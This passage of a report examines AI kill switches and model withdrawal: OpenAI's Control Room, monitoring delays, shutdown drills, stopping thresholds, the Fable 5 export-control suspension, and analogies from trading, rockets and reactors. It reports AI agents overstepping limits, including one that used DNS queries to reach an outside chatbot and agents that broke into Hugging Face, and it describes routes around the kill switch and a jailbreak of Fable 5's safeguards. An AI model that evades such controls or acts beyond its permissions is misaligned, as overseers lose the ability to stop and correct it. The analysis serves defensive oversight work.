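5. The engine checks that the job still has permission, then produces the output.
6. If a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room marks the identifier as stopped.
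7. The job sends another request with the same identifier, the check fails, and the engine refuses.

A job can use several models on different engines, and an engine can serve several jobs, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. Stopping a job's identifier cuts it off from every engine it uses without affecting other teams' work. Switching off a single engine would interrupt other teams, and the suspicious job could continue on another engine.

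The arrangement has to prevent a stopped job from returning under another name. The job's program is still running, and engineers often set programs on large clusters to restart after a failure. If the restarted program could register as a new job, the stop might last only seconds. A stop order should therefore also suspend the safety case or block new registrations from that program. Identifiers must be hard to copy too, or a stopped job could use another job's. This risk is realistic because the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had first exploited weaknesses in OpenAI's shared research infrastructure.

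### Why the check sits in the inference engine

Raj reports that OpenAI considers research teams' programs a poor place for critical protections, because many teams write them and change them often. The company therefore did not tell every team to build a stop function into its own program. Suppose that 200 programs each had a stop function that worked with 99% probability, independently of the others. About two of the functions would be broken, and nobody would know which ones until they tried to use them. The chance that all 200 worked would be only 13% (0.99 to the power of 200).

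Research jobs reach their models through a small number of inference code paths, which OpenAI manages more centrally. A kill-switch check in those paths works even if the job's own code is broken. Stopping the model's output there also halts reinforcement learning, because the model learns from its own new output.

Control Room would have no control over an engine without the check. OpenAI runs continuous sweeps, partly with AI agents, to find engines that bypass or disable Control Room, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. The article adds that the company has not published an independent security assessment showing that it has closed every such route. A sweep also finds an unauthorised engine only after somebody has started it. As a further barrier, a developer could encrypt the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its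 behaviour) and give the key only to engines that have the check.

### Why a stop can take 35 seconds

OpenAI says a job can continue to make progress for up to 35 seconds after Control Room receives a stop order. It attributes the delay to a cache, which it says it needs because of the number of requests. The cache temporarily stores recent answers, so software can reuse a recent permission instead of contacting the central service every time.

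If a stored permission lasts 30 seconds and a job makes 100 requests a second, one check covers 3,000 requests. But if somebody orders a stop five seconds after the engine stores the permission, the job can continue for another 25 seconds, until the permission expires.

OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*. One way would be to check every request with the central service, but this would greatly increase traffic. Another would be to send each stop order straight to the engines, which would then delete the stored permission. The expiry time would still be useful if an order failed to reach an engine.

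Thirty-five seconds is short for a person but long for a large group of agents. As an illustration, take 1,000 agents that each act every 2 seconds:

```
1,000 agents / 2 seconds       = 500 actions a second
500 actions a second × 35 s    = 17,500 actions
```

The agents could take up to 17,500 actions after the stop order. Most would probably be harmless steps such as opening a file, but a single deleted backup or published password could do serious damage. Limiting how often agents can take consequential actions reduces this risk even if the switch gets no faster. If software allows each agent one outside message a minute, the group can send at most 1,000 messages in the 35 seconds.

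### If Control Room itself fails

Control Room is fail-closed. If a fault or an attacker takes the service down, the engines refuse all requests until the service works again. Without this rule, anyone who disabled the switch could keep a forbidden job running. CIOL reports that the rule already applied to research on frontier models at the time of the announcement, and that OpenAI expected to extend it to the remaining research within days.

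All research that depends on Control Room therefore stops whenever the service is down. If it worked 99.9% of the time, researchers would lose nearly 9 hours a year, and at 99.99% they would lose about 53 minutes. An attacker who could not steal anything could still halt the company's research by taking the service down, though for a dangerous model that is better than the reverse.

During a long outage, a team with a deadline will ask to run without the check, and any bypass an engineer builds to allow this is also a way around the kill switch. It is safer to have no bypass and to run several copies of the service in different places, so that one failure doesn't stop everything.

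A fail-closed switch doesn't protect against a failed monitor. At OpenAI, an AI model monitors every frontier reinforcement-learning job for signs of trouble. If that monitor crashed, it would send no stop orders, and the service would keep accepting the job's requests. A developer can address this by having each monitor report every minute that it is working, and halting the job when the reports stop.

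### What the stop leaves behind

Once a job's permission ends, the job can't get any more output from the model, but its program may keep running. Anything the model has already started may also keep running, and the stop doesn't undo what the model has done.

| What remains | Why stopping the model doesn't deal with it | What staff have to do |
|---|---|---|
| A script that the model wrote and started | It needs no further output from the model | End it and isolate the machine |
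| Passwords or keys that the model copied | They still open the same accounts | Replace them |
| Messages or files sent outside | Other people have them | Tell the recipients |
| A half-finished change to a database | The model stopped in the middle | Restore a backup or finish the change by hand |
| Work passed to another company's model | It runs on that company's engines | Ask the company to stop it |

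The incident of 20 September 2026 is an example of the last row. An OpenAI agent in training used DNS queries, which computers normally use to look up internet addresses, to reach an outside chatbot. Control Room could have cut off the agent but not the chatbot.

Some of this damage depends on how staff stop the job. *Control Channel*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes several commands in Inspect, the institute's software for running evaluations. Cancelling ends a running task. Draining starts no new test runs but lets those in progress finish. Pausing also prevents new runs, and a full pause holds the runs in progress too. Staff can resume a paused task later. Draining suits an evaluation with a harmless mistake in it, because the finished runs may still be useful. It would be a poor choice for an agent that appears to be attacking something, because the agent could finish the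 attack. A full pause is better for an alert that nobody has confirmed, because a false alarm then delays the job instead of ending it.

Other products cut off the resources an agent needs instead of stopping the model behind it. One is the "Agent Kill Switch" sold by MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). If staff stop the model and also close the accounts it was using, a leftover script can no longer log in to them.

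Control Room also covers only research, so the 35-second limit doesn't apply to ChatGPT. OpenAI runs its public services on more centralised systems, which it says already have tools for taking a model offline. The GPT-4o rollback took a day, but it isn't a fair measure of those tools because OpenAI was replacing the model, not just switching it off.

### Most of the delay comes before the stop order

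Stopping a model takes time to notice the problem, decide to act and carry out the order. In another illustration, the same 1,000 agents start doing something harmful, a monitor takes 5 minutes to detect it, and the staff take 20 minutes to decide to act.

| Part | Time | Share of the total | Actions by the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 5 min | 20% | 150,000 |
| Human decision | 20 min | 78% | 600,000 |
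| Switching off | 35 s | 2% | 17,500 |
| Total | 25 min 35 s | 100% | 767,500 |

An instant switch would prevent 17,500 of the 767,500 actions. Halving the time for the decision would prevent 300,000.

In the September incident, switching would have accounted for an even smaller share of the delay. CIOL reports that the monitor raised an alert about 12 minutes after the agent's request, and that a person acknowledged it roughly 3 minutes later. OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours after the alert. Staff had expected the monitoring system to end the run automatically, and when it didn't, they were unsure whether to stop it themselves. A 35-second switch would have taken about 0.4% of the time between the request and the stop.

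In August, OpenAI said it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring flagged something concerning. The September alert came well within that target. If the run also fell under OpenAI's existing rule of pausing after 30 minutes unless staff can rule out a false alarm, the stop came about two hours late. A faster switch would not have prevented that delay, and Diario TI notes that OpenAI's announcement doesn't explicitly connect Control Room with it.

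A clearer rule would have helped more. For serious alerts, the monitor could pause the job at once, and people could then decide whether it should continue. In the illustration, that would remove the 20-minute delay and prevent 600,000 actions. The amount of job time wasted would depend on how often the monitor is wrong. Ten false alarms a day, each pausing one job for 20 minutes, would waste 200 minutes, which would matter little to a laboratory running hundreds of jobs. A thousand a day would waste 20,000 minutes, which would be much harder to absorb. OpenAI's monitors can already make Control Room stop a job, depending on the alert's severity, but CIOL found no published figures on how often they do so or how many alerts are false.

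A monitor may also miss an attack, and if nobody notices the attack, even an instant switch won't stop it. Anthropic tested its monitoring for Claude Opus 4.6, one of its earlier 2026 models, against 40 simulated attacks with ten trials of each. According to Axios, the monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only 8 of the 40 every time. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so the result doesn't show what share of ordinary misbehaviour gets through. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, then spent three weeks attacking the system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

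Developers may therefore gain more from better monitors than from faster switches, though OpenAI says its own monitoring takes a meaningful amount of computing power. In August the company extended its monitoring requirement beyond training and evaluations to every use of Astra with tools, because of the model's possible cyber capabilities.

### Copies and customers beyond the developer's reach

Control Room works because OpenAI runs the engines. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control. Anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own computers, with an engine that never contacts the developer. If the developer builds in a check, a user can remove it.

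Deleting the model file from the original website prevents new downloads from there, but earlier users keep their copies and can pass them on. Many will have trained the model further or compressed it, so a search for the original file would miss their versions. Withdrawing the licence may persuade companies with lawyers to stop using the model, but not criminals. A government order under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would have the same limit, because the developer could obey it fully while thousands of copies kept running, and stolen weights would be just as hard to recall.

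For open weights, the decision to publish is the last one the developer fully controls. A release council should ask for stronger evidence than it would for a hosted model, since it can't count on a later withdrawal. It can also require the developer to offer the model as a hosted service for several months first, so that faults found in that time can still be corrected. The delay won't reveal every problem, because people who download a model can strip out its safeguards and retrain it in ways that a hosted service doesn't allow.

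Selling a model through cloud companies creates a milder form of the problem. If the cloud company runs the engines, the developer has to ask it to stop them, and some of the cloud company's customers may sell products built on the model. If the developer, the cloud company and one of these customers each needed 30 minutes to confirm an order and act on it, the last users would lose the model after 90 minutes. The contract should let the developer order an immediate stop, name a contact who answers at night, and require the cloud company to take part in drills.

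A stop is also harder to order when customers depend on the model. If a hospital uses it to sort urgent messages, switching it off without warning could harm patients. Executives know this, so they will hesitate and take longer to decide. Fail-closed design carries the same risk in a public service, because a fault in the control system would cut off every customer at once.

The developer can make the decision to stop a model easier by keeping an older one ready, provided that the older one doesn't share the fault. It can also build the switch so that staff can turn off one ability, such as web access, and leave the rest running. Customers whose work is critical need a procedure that uses no AI model, and they should try it before an emergency.

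### Proposals for switches in hardware

Control Room is software, so it is only as secure as the computers that run it. A model that is good at finding security flaws might find one in those computers. TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'* reports that Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, called in September 2025 for real-time kill switches in the hardware of future AI infrastructure. A signal could shut down a chip with such a switch, and the software running on the chip could not block it.

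Ho was describing what future systems would need, and the system that OpenAI announced fourteen months later works in the inference engine. Anyone assessing a developer's controls should count a hardware switch only after seeing it stop a real machine.

A switch in the chip also has practical drawbacks. When one engine serves several jobs, the switch would probably stop all of them, so staff might hesitate to use it. Chips that companies have already installed would not have it. Anyone who obtained the stop signal could shut down a data centre, so the signal would be a valuable target. A hardware switch is the only kind that might stop a model running from downloaded weights, but it could do so only if most suitable chips had it, their owners couldn't disable it, and governments agreed on who could send the signal.

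Operators can already cut the power to a building. This is crude but useful as a last resort if the logs are stored elsewhere and staff have decided beforehand who may do it.

### A shutdown drill

A developer can't assume that a switch still works because it worked when engineers built it. Researchers change their programs, engineers update the engines, and the people on call move to other jobs. A drill should test the people as well as the software, on the real research system but with a harmless job. A plan might read:

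```
stop:      a harmless job with 200 agents, running on three engines,
           one of which also serves another team
trigger:   one agent breaks a planted rule, at a time that only
           the organiser knows
clock:     starts at the violation, not at the alert
pass:      the job is paused within 30 minutes of the violation, and
           model output ends within 35 seconds of the stop order
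safety:    the organiser can end the drill at any moment
```

The organiser should record when the agent broke the rule, when the monitor raised the alert, when a person acknowledged it, when somebody gave the order to stop, when the model produced its last output, and when anything the agents had started made its last change. A single total would not show which step caused a delay. In the September incident, the separate times would have shown that the alert and acknowledgement came quickly, followed by a gap of more than two hours.

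After the stop, the organiser checks what still works:

- The other team's job on the shared engine should continue normally.
- The stopped job should get no output when it tries again with its old identifier, with a new registration or through another engine.
- The logs should be complete up to the last output, because investigators will need them.
- The on-call staff should still be able to reach each other, close accounts and isolate machines. If they rely on an AI assistant for any of this, they should find out whether the stop has disabled it.

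A separate test should make Control Room unreachable for a small part of the system, to confirm that the engines there refuse requests. This may also disable monitors that run on the same engines, which does no harm while everything is stopped, but the monitors must restart before the jobs do. The organiser can also start an engine without the check and measure how long the sweeps take to find it.

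How often to repeat the drill depends on how long the developer is willing to have a broken switch without knowing. If faults appear at random times, a broken switch will go unnoticed for half the interval between tests on average. That is about six weeks with a quarterly drill and two weeks with a monthly one. Software can test the technical part every hour by starting and stopping a tiny job, which cuts the average for that part to 30 minutes. Hourly tests also give about 720 measurements a month. If none exceeds 35 seconds, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives an upper limit of about 0.4% for the share of slower stops, at least for small jobs under ordinary load.

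Drills that involve people should be less frequent, because a surprise drill every week would teach staff to assume that each alert is another exercise. Once a quarter is a reasonable start, with at least one drill a year at night or on a holiday. The developer should also run one after any major change to the engines, the cache, the monitors or the on-call team, and repeat a failed drill within days of fixing the problem.

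## When to withdraw a model, and who may restart it

During the incident of 20 September 2026, OpenAI's staff had an alert and the means to stop the training run, but took about two and a half hours to do so because they were unsure whether to act themselves. A developer can remove most of that doubt by deciding beforehand what counts as a reason to stop, who may act without asking anyone, what users get while the model is unavailable, whom to tell, and what evidence would justify a restart.

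### How much suspicion is enough

Someone deciding whether to stop a model can make two mistakes: leaving a faulty model running, or switching off a sound one. Suppose that a real fault does damage *H* in every hour the model keeps running, that a needless outage costs *D* an hour, and that the fault is real with probability *p*. The expected losses over the next hour are:

```
keep running:   p × H
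stop:           (1 - p) × D

stop if   p × H > (1 - p) × D
that is,  p > D / (H + D)
```

If *H* is 20 times *D*, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. An engineer who thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is leaking customers' files should therefore stop it, even though nine out of ten such stops will be unnecessary.

| Harm from the fault, compared with a needless outage | Stop if the chance of a fault exceeds | Confidence needed to keep running or restart |
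|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 50% |
| 5 times | 17% | 83% |
| 20 times | 5% | 95% |
| 100 times | 1% | 99% |

*H* should include only the harm beyond what the outage itself would cause. If a hospital loses the assistant that sorts its messages, patients may suffer whether or not the suspected fault was real.

Having a replacement model lowers the threshold. If an older version without the fault can take over and spare users three-quarters of the loss, *D* falls by three-quarters and the threshold drops from 5% to about 1.2%.

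The rule also treats every hour alike, but most of the damage from a published password happens at once, and some harm can't be undone. It doesn't account for what people could learn by waiting. If a five-minute test would settle the question and five minutes of harm is bearable, they should run the test first.

Each stop may also cause one-off losses, such as interrupted work and customers who leave. If a needless stop does as much extra damage as ten more hours of outage, the threshold for a one-hour stop rises from 5% to about 35%. The developer bears much of *D*, while users and strangers bear much of *H*. A company that bore only a tenth of the harm would wait until it was 33% sure, rather than 5%, before stopping the model.

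*p* is the hardest number to estimate, because nobody can reliably tell a 3% suspicion from an 8% one in the middle of the night. Developers therefore do better to make the calculation in advance and use it to choose warning signs that people or software can recognise.

### Many may stop, few may restart

The same threshold applies to a restart. If 5% suspicion is enough to stop a model, people should be about 95% sure that it is sound before they bring it back. A single alarming transcript can justify the suspicion, but becoming that sure requires examining the logs, finding the cause, repairing it, testing the repair and searching for related faults. Many employees could come across the transcript, but only a few will have seen all of this work.

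The chance of a mistaken restart also depends on how many people can authorize one. Suppose a model is still faulty, and each of 20 people has an independent 5% chance of wrongly believing it fixed. If any of them can restart it alone, the chance that somebody does is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). If two named people must both agree, it is 0.25%. Giving 20 people the power to stop a model likewise makes a needless stop more likely, but that is usually less harmful, and someone can correct it within hours.

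A developer might divide the powers like this:

| Sign | Who may act alone | First step | Evidence for a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent crosses a security boundary | The monitor, or anyone on call | Pause the job and close its accounts | Staff know the cause, have traced the damage, and see the same attempt fail in a copy of the system |
| Staff reproduce a dangerous answer that a user reported | The safety lead on call | Turn off that ability, or send such requests to an older model | The repair also blocks variants that its authors had not seen |
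| The model's manner changes across many conversations | The head of safety or of the product | Restore the previous version | The new version passes a test for the fault, and experts have used it |
| A government orders a withdrawal | The chief executive or a named deputy | Do what the order requires | The authority gives written permission |

Nobody should be penalized for stopping a model in good faith, even if the stop turns out to be needless. An engineer who expects to spend the next week defending her decision will wait for proof before she acts. Nobody whose bonus depends on the launch should help approve a restart, for the same reason that they should not help approve the original release.

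### The Fable 5 suspension

The best-documented withdrawal of a frontier model began as a government decision. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Fable 5, the version for the general public, had strong safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that block dangerous-looking requests). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

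The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations spent thousands of hours in total helping to attack Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. A person close to the company said the government had approved the release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way past the safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report, and on Friday 12 June officials phoned Anthropic.

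The two sides describe those calls differently. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites an official who said the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release. Another official told Politico that the government had pleaded with Anthropic for hours to cooperate and turned to export controls only as "a last resort", according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. A third accused the company of "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

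At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required a licence for any export or transfer of the two models to a foreign person "wherever located", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered foreign residents and Anthropic's foreign employees.

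### Why everyone lost access

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An internet address suggests where someone is, but a French citizen in Chicago still counted as a foreign person. Checking every account holder's passport would not have been enough either. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many companies had built the models into their own software, which could pass on requests from foreign staff. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for all customers.

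Anthropic also had to involve its resellers. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sells access to Claude through its cloud, said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to the notice copied in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). That copy is timestamped 1:26 a.m. on 13 June, 36 minutes after IsDown's record of Anthropic's own notice, *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026).

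Neither copy gives a time zone. Anthropic posted its notice about seven and a half hours after the letter arrived if the times are Eastern, or about three and a half hours after if they are UTC. The models may have gone offline somewhat before the notice, but either interval is much longer than the 35 seconds that OpenAI's Control Room allows for stopping a research job.

The fallback was Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that the order did not cover. Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, switched its customers' custom agents from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, and Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026) lists the incident at almost 19 days. Anthropic and AWS both told customers immediately that the other models still worked. A withdrawal notice should include that information, because customers need to know whether to rewrite their software right away or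 accept weaker answers for a while.

The older model was a poor substitute for some users. Around 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, arguing that it had taken the best models away from defenders while rivals abroad were advancing quickly. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, said British hospitals had been piloting the model. Bracy also quotes the lawyer Brian Hengesbaugh, who advises companies to plan for AI models becoming unavailable.

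### The government's reason and Anthropic's objection

Reuters reports that Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. On this view, the government did not need an example of an actual attack, because each day of access might do lasting damage if a hostile intelligence service could get the full abilities of Mythos 5 through the public version.

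Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, later defended the decision before Congress. S&P Global (2026) reports that he declined to say whether Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He said the government based the order on its evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He acknowledged that other departments had not formally reviewed the order, but said the law didn't require such a review for a letter that informs one company of a new licence requirement.

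Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed its facts and procedure. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic argued that no developer can currently make a model immune to every bypass, and that recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people over a narrow one would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard applied to everyone.

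The company wrote that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Both sides could have used the same stopping rule and reached opposite answers because they estimated *H* differently. The government based its estimate on what a foreign intelligence service might do with a Mythos-class model. Anthropic based its estimate on what the reported bypass added to tools that attackers already had, which it considered close to nothing. Anthropic's later tests support its view of the reported bypass, because every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. But officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the model's full cyber abilities, which Anthropic denies. Neither Amazon's report nor the government's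 assessment appears to be public, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

The procedure is easier to judge. An official who fears irreversible harm can reasonably ask for a pause before finishing an investigation. But if the company's source is right, the government asked for one within 90 minutes without saying what was wrong, so Anthropic's engineers could not test the concern or offer a smaller remedy, such as turning off security tasks. A pause based on thin evidence is also easier to defend if it ends automatically after a few days unless the authority gives reasons. Neither side has described such a limit in the June order.

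### How the models came back

The government eased the order in stages. On 26 June it let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes a letter in which Lutnick found that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners. The permission covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. By approving organisations instead of individuals, the government avoided the nationality check that had made the first order unworkable.

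Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic, it stops that technique in more than 99% of cases, and Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Kessler had said the department assesses such risks at CAISI, so CAISI's reported praise for the old safeguards makes the reason for the order harder to understand.

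The Commerce Department withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters report that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that these commitments were to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity.

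These are promises about conduct, not results that a tester could check before the restart. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. The 99% figure is a result, but it covers one known technique, and the next attacker will probably try another.

The company and several partners have since begun work on a common scale for the severity of bypasses. Anthropic proposes to score each one on four questions:

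- How much does it add to what existing tools can do?
- For how many different harmful tasks does it work?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn into an attack?
- How easily can someone find it?

If developers and officials had agreed on such a scale before June, they could have argued about four scores instead of the single word "jailbreak". The proposal still has a gap for the most severe class, such as a bypass that attackers are using against power grids or banks. Anthropic promises to start preliminary countermeasures "upon confirmation of severity", but when the possible harm is that large, the stopping rule calls for action at a few per cent suspicion, well before anyone can confirm the severity.

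### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

People had weeks to argue about Fable 5, but the American brokerage Knight Capital had only minutes to act on 1 August 2012. Its software sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)'s *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes the morning in detail.

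Knight had installed new trading code over several days, but a technician missed one of its eight servers. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on. When customers' orders arrived with that setting, the missed server began sending orders to the market. It did not stop when it had bought or sold enough, because in 2005 engineers had moved the part of the code that kept count without retesting Power Peg.

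From about 8:01 a.m., Knight's system sent staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of others, so at the average rate the account would have passed its limit within a second. But the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block an order. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

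Knight's engineers then tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, in effect rolling them back to a version that contained the fault. This reactivated Power Peg on those servers too, and the losses grew faster. Disconnecting the system would have been safer, but the firm had given its engineers no guidance on when to do that.

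The SEC's market-access rule, adopted in 2010, already required brokers to have controls that block orders once a firm passes a preset financial limit. Knight had an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one trading group, so it knew how to build one. The firm paid $12 million to settle the charges in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

### Rockets and reactors

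Rocket engineers have moved the decision to stop a flight from people to machines. At American launch sites, a range safety officer on the ground traditionally watched each rocket's path and sent a radio command to destroy it if it crossed a line drawn to protect people below. When Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into flight, its two boosters kept flying, and the range safety officer destroyed them about 37 seconds later.

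In February 2017 SpaceX launched a Falcon 9 from Florida that relied on an automatic system instead. Computers on the rocket compare its position and speed with stored limits and fire the destructive charges if it crosses them. This system needs fewer people and less equipment on the ground, and it still works if the rocket loses radio contact. The change removed little human judgement, because the officer had mostly been applying limits that specialists worked out before the launch, and those specialists still write the limits.

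A fast decision is of little use if the mechanism is weak. On the first full test flight of SpaceX's Starship, in April 2023, the automatic destruct system fired its charges, but the rocket took roughly 40 seconds to break up.

Nuclear engineers design reactors to shut down automatically, with people as a backup. A reactor's protection system measures conditions such as power, pressure and water level, and shuts the reactor down if they pass set limits. In a common design, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. Cutting power to the magnets drops the rods into the core within a few seconds and stops the chain reaction, so a loss of electricity also shuts the reactor down.

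Many plants have four sets of sensors and shut down when any two agree. If each set independently gives a false alarm 1% of the time and misses 1% of real problems, the combination gives a false alarm about 0.06% of the time and misses about 0.0004% of real problems. A developer could combine AI monitors in the same way, but the gain would be smaller if the monitors tend to make the same errors.

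Operators can also shut down a nuclear reactor by hand. At the Salem plant in New Jersey on 25 February 1983, the protection system signalled a shutdown, but both circuit breakers that should have released the control rods failed to open. An operator shut down the reactor manually about 30 seconds later. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission then asked the country's plants to describe how they determine whether a restart is safe after an unplanned shutdown, including their criteria and who has the authority to decide.

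### When a person is too slow

The time available depends on how much harm is tolerable and how fast it builds up:

```
time available = tolerable loss / loss per minute

a person is too slow if
    time to notice + time to decide + time to act > time available
```

Knight lost about $10 million for each minute of faulty trading. To limit the loss to $20 million, its staff would have had to notice the problem, decide what to do and disconnect within two minutes, but they were still looking for the cause after 45 minutes.

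| Case | Time before serious harm | What should act first | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty trading software | Seconds to minutes | A limit that blocks orders | Set the limit and approve the restart |
| A rocket off course | Seconds | The computer on board | Write the flight limits |
| A reactor outside its limits | Seconds to minutes | The protection system | Shut it down by hand if the system fails, and approve the restart |
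| AI agents attacking a network | Seconds to minutes | A monitor that pauses the job | Investigate, then end or resume the job |
| A chatbot that has begun to flatter | Days | People | Decide whether the change is a fault, and restore an older version |

Software can stop a model before a person does only if it has something to measure. Trading limits and reactor pressure are numbers, but OpenAI had no such number for flattery when it withdrew its GPT-4o update in April 2025. If harm comes quickly and software can't detect it, neither a person nor software will stop it in time. The developer then has to slow the model down, for example by capping the money it can transfer in an hour, or deny it permission to take the risky action.

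Setting up an automatic stop also requires an estimate of *D*. A false alarm that destroys a rocket or cuts off every hospital using a model does far more harm than one that pauses a research job, so the more harmful stops justify more sensors, better evidence or a smaller first step.

### Legal powers to withdraw a model

The June order relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers technology exports. An expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never before used this power over emerging technologies. Others doubted that the law applied, because a company that runs a model on its own computers and sends answers to users doesn't normally export the model. Anthropic complied and the controls ended within three weeks, which left open whether the law applied. According to S&P Global, Kessler told Congress that companies now know his agency has tools to limit the spread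 of their models. Lawmakers from both parties questioned the agency's approach.

The European Union has a more explicit power. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, where necessary and appropriate. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models since August 2026. It may first open a structured dialogue with the provider, and it can make the provider's promises binding. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

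This is closer to the process that Anthropic asked for, but dialogue and formal requests take time, so during a fast attack the developer would still have to stop the model first. The power also covers only the European market, so the Commission could not cut off users in the United States the way the American order cut off users in Europe. According to Sobhan, some European lawmakers called the American ability to do this a "kill switch" and cited it as a reason for Europe to build its own AI.

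California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 but which never became law, would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down promptly. Developers would have had to build in this ability before they started training. The "full shutdown" had to cover training and every copy under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded. Developers would also have had to describe when they would use it and consider whether a sudden shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

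Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost without considering whether anyone used them in high-risk settings. SB 53, the narrower law he signed a year later, does not require developers to be able to shut a model down.

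## How other safety-critical industries authorise release

Drug makers, aircraft manufacturers and banks had to decide who may release a risky product long before AI developers did. In each field someone gives final approval, but what they approve differs. A drug company's signatory confirms that a batch matches a medicine the regulator has already accepted, while an aviation regulator accepts a design that nobody has flown in service. Five questions help compare these approvals with an AI developer's release authority: what each person approves, against which standard, what they risk personally, how independent they are of the people who want the release, and what happened when the approval failed.

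### Medicines: a signature for every batch

In the European Union, a regulator first authorises a medicine, largely on the evidence of clinical trials. A professional called a Qualified Person (QP) must then certify every batch before the company can sell it.

According to GMP-Verlag's *What are the responsibilities of the Qualified Person*, the Qualified Person (QP) makes sure that each batch of a medicine complies with national law, the medicine's marketing authorisation and good manufacturing practice. The QP checks that the batch is what the regulator approved, but doesn't judge whether the medicine works.

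The detailed rules, in the European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), took effect in April 2016 and separate a few duties that the QP must personally ensure from 21 others, such as checks on starting materials, that colleagues can carry out. *The new Annex 16 is coming into Force* explains that the QP may rely on the company's quality systems for those 21 duties but "should have on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded". A release authority at an AI developer could divide its work the same way. It might personally confirm which version the engineers tested and read the most severe transcripts. The evaluation team could run the tests, and the release authority could inspect that team's work a few times a year.

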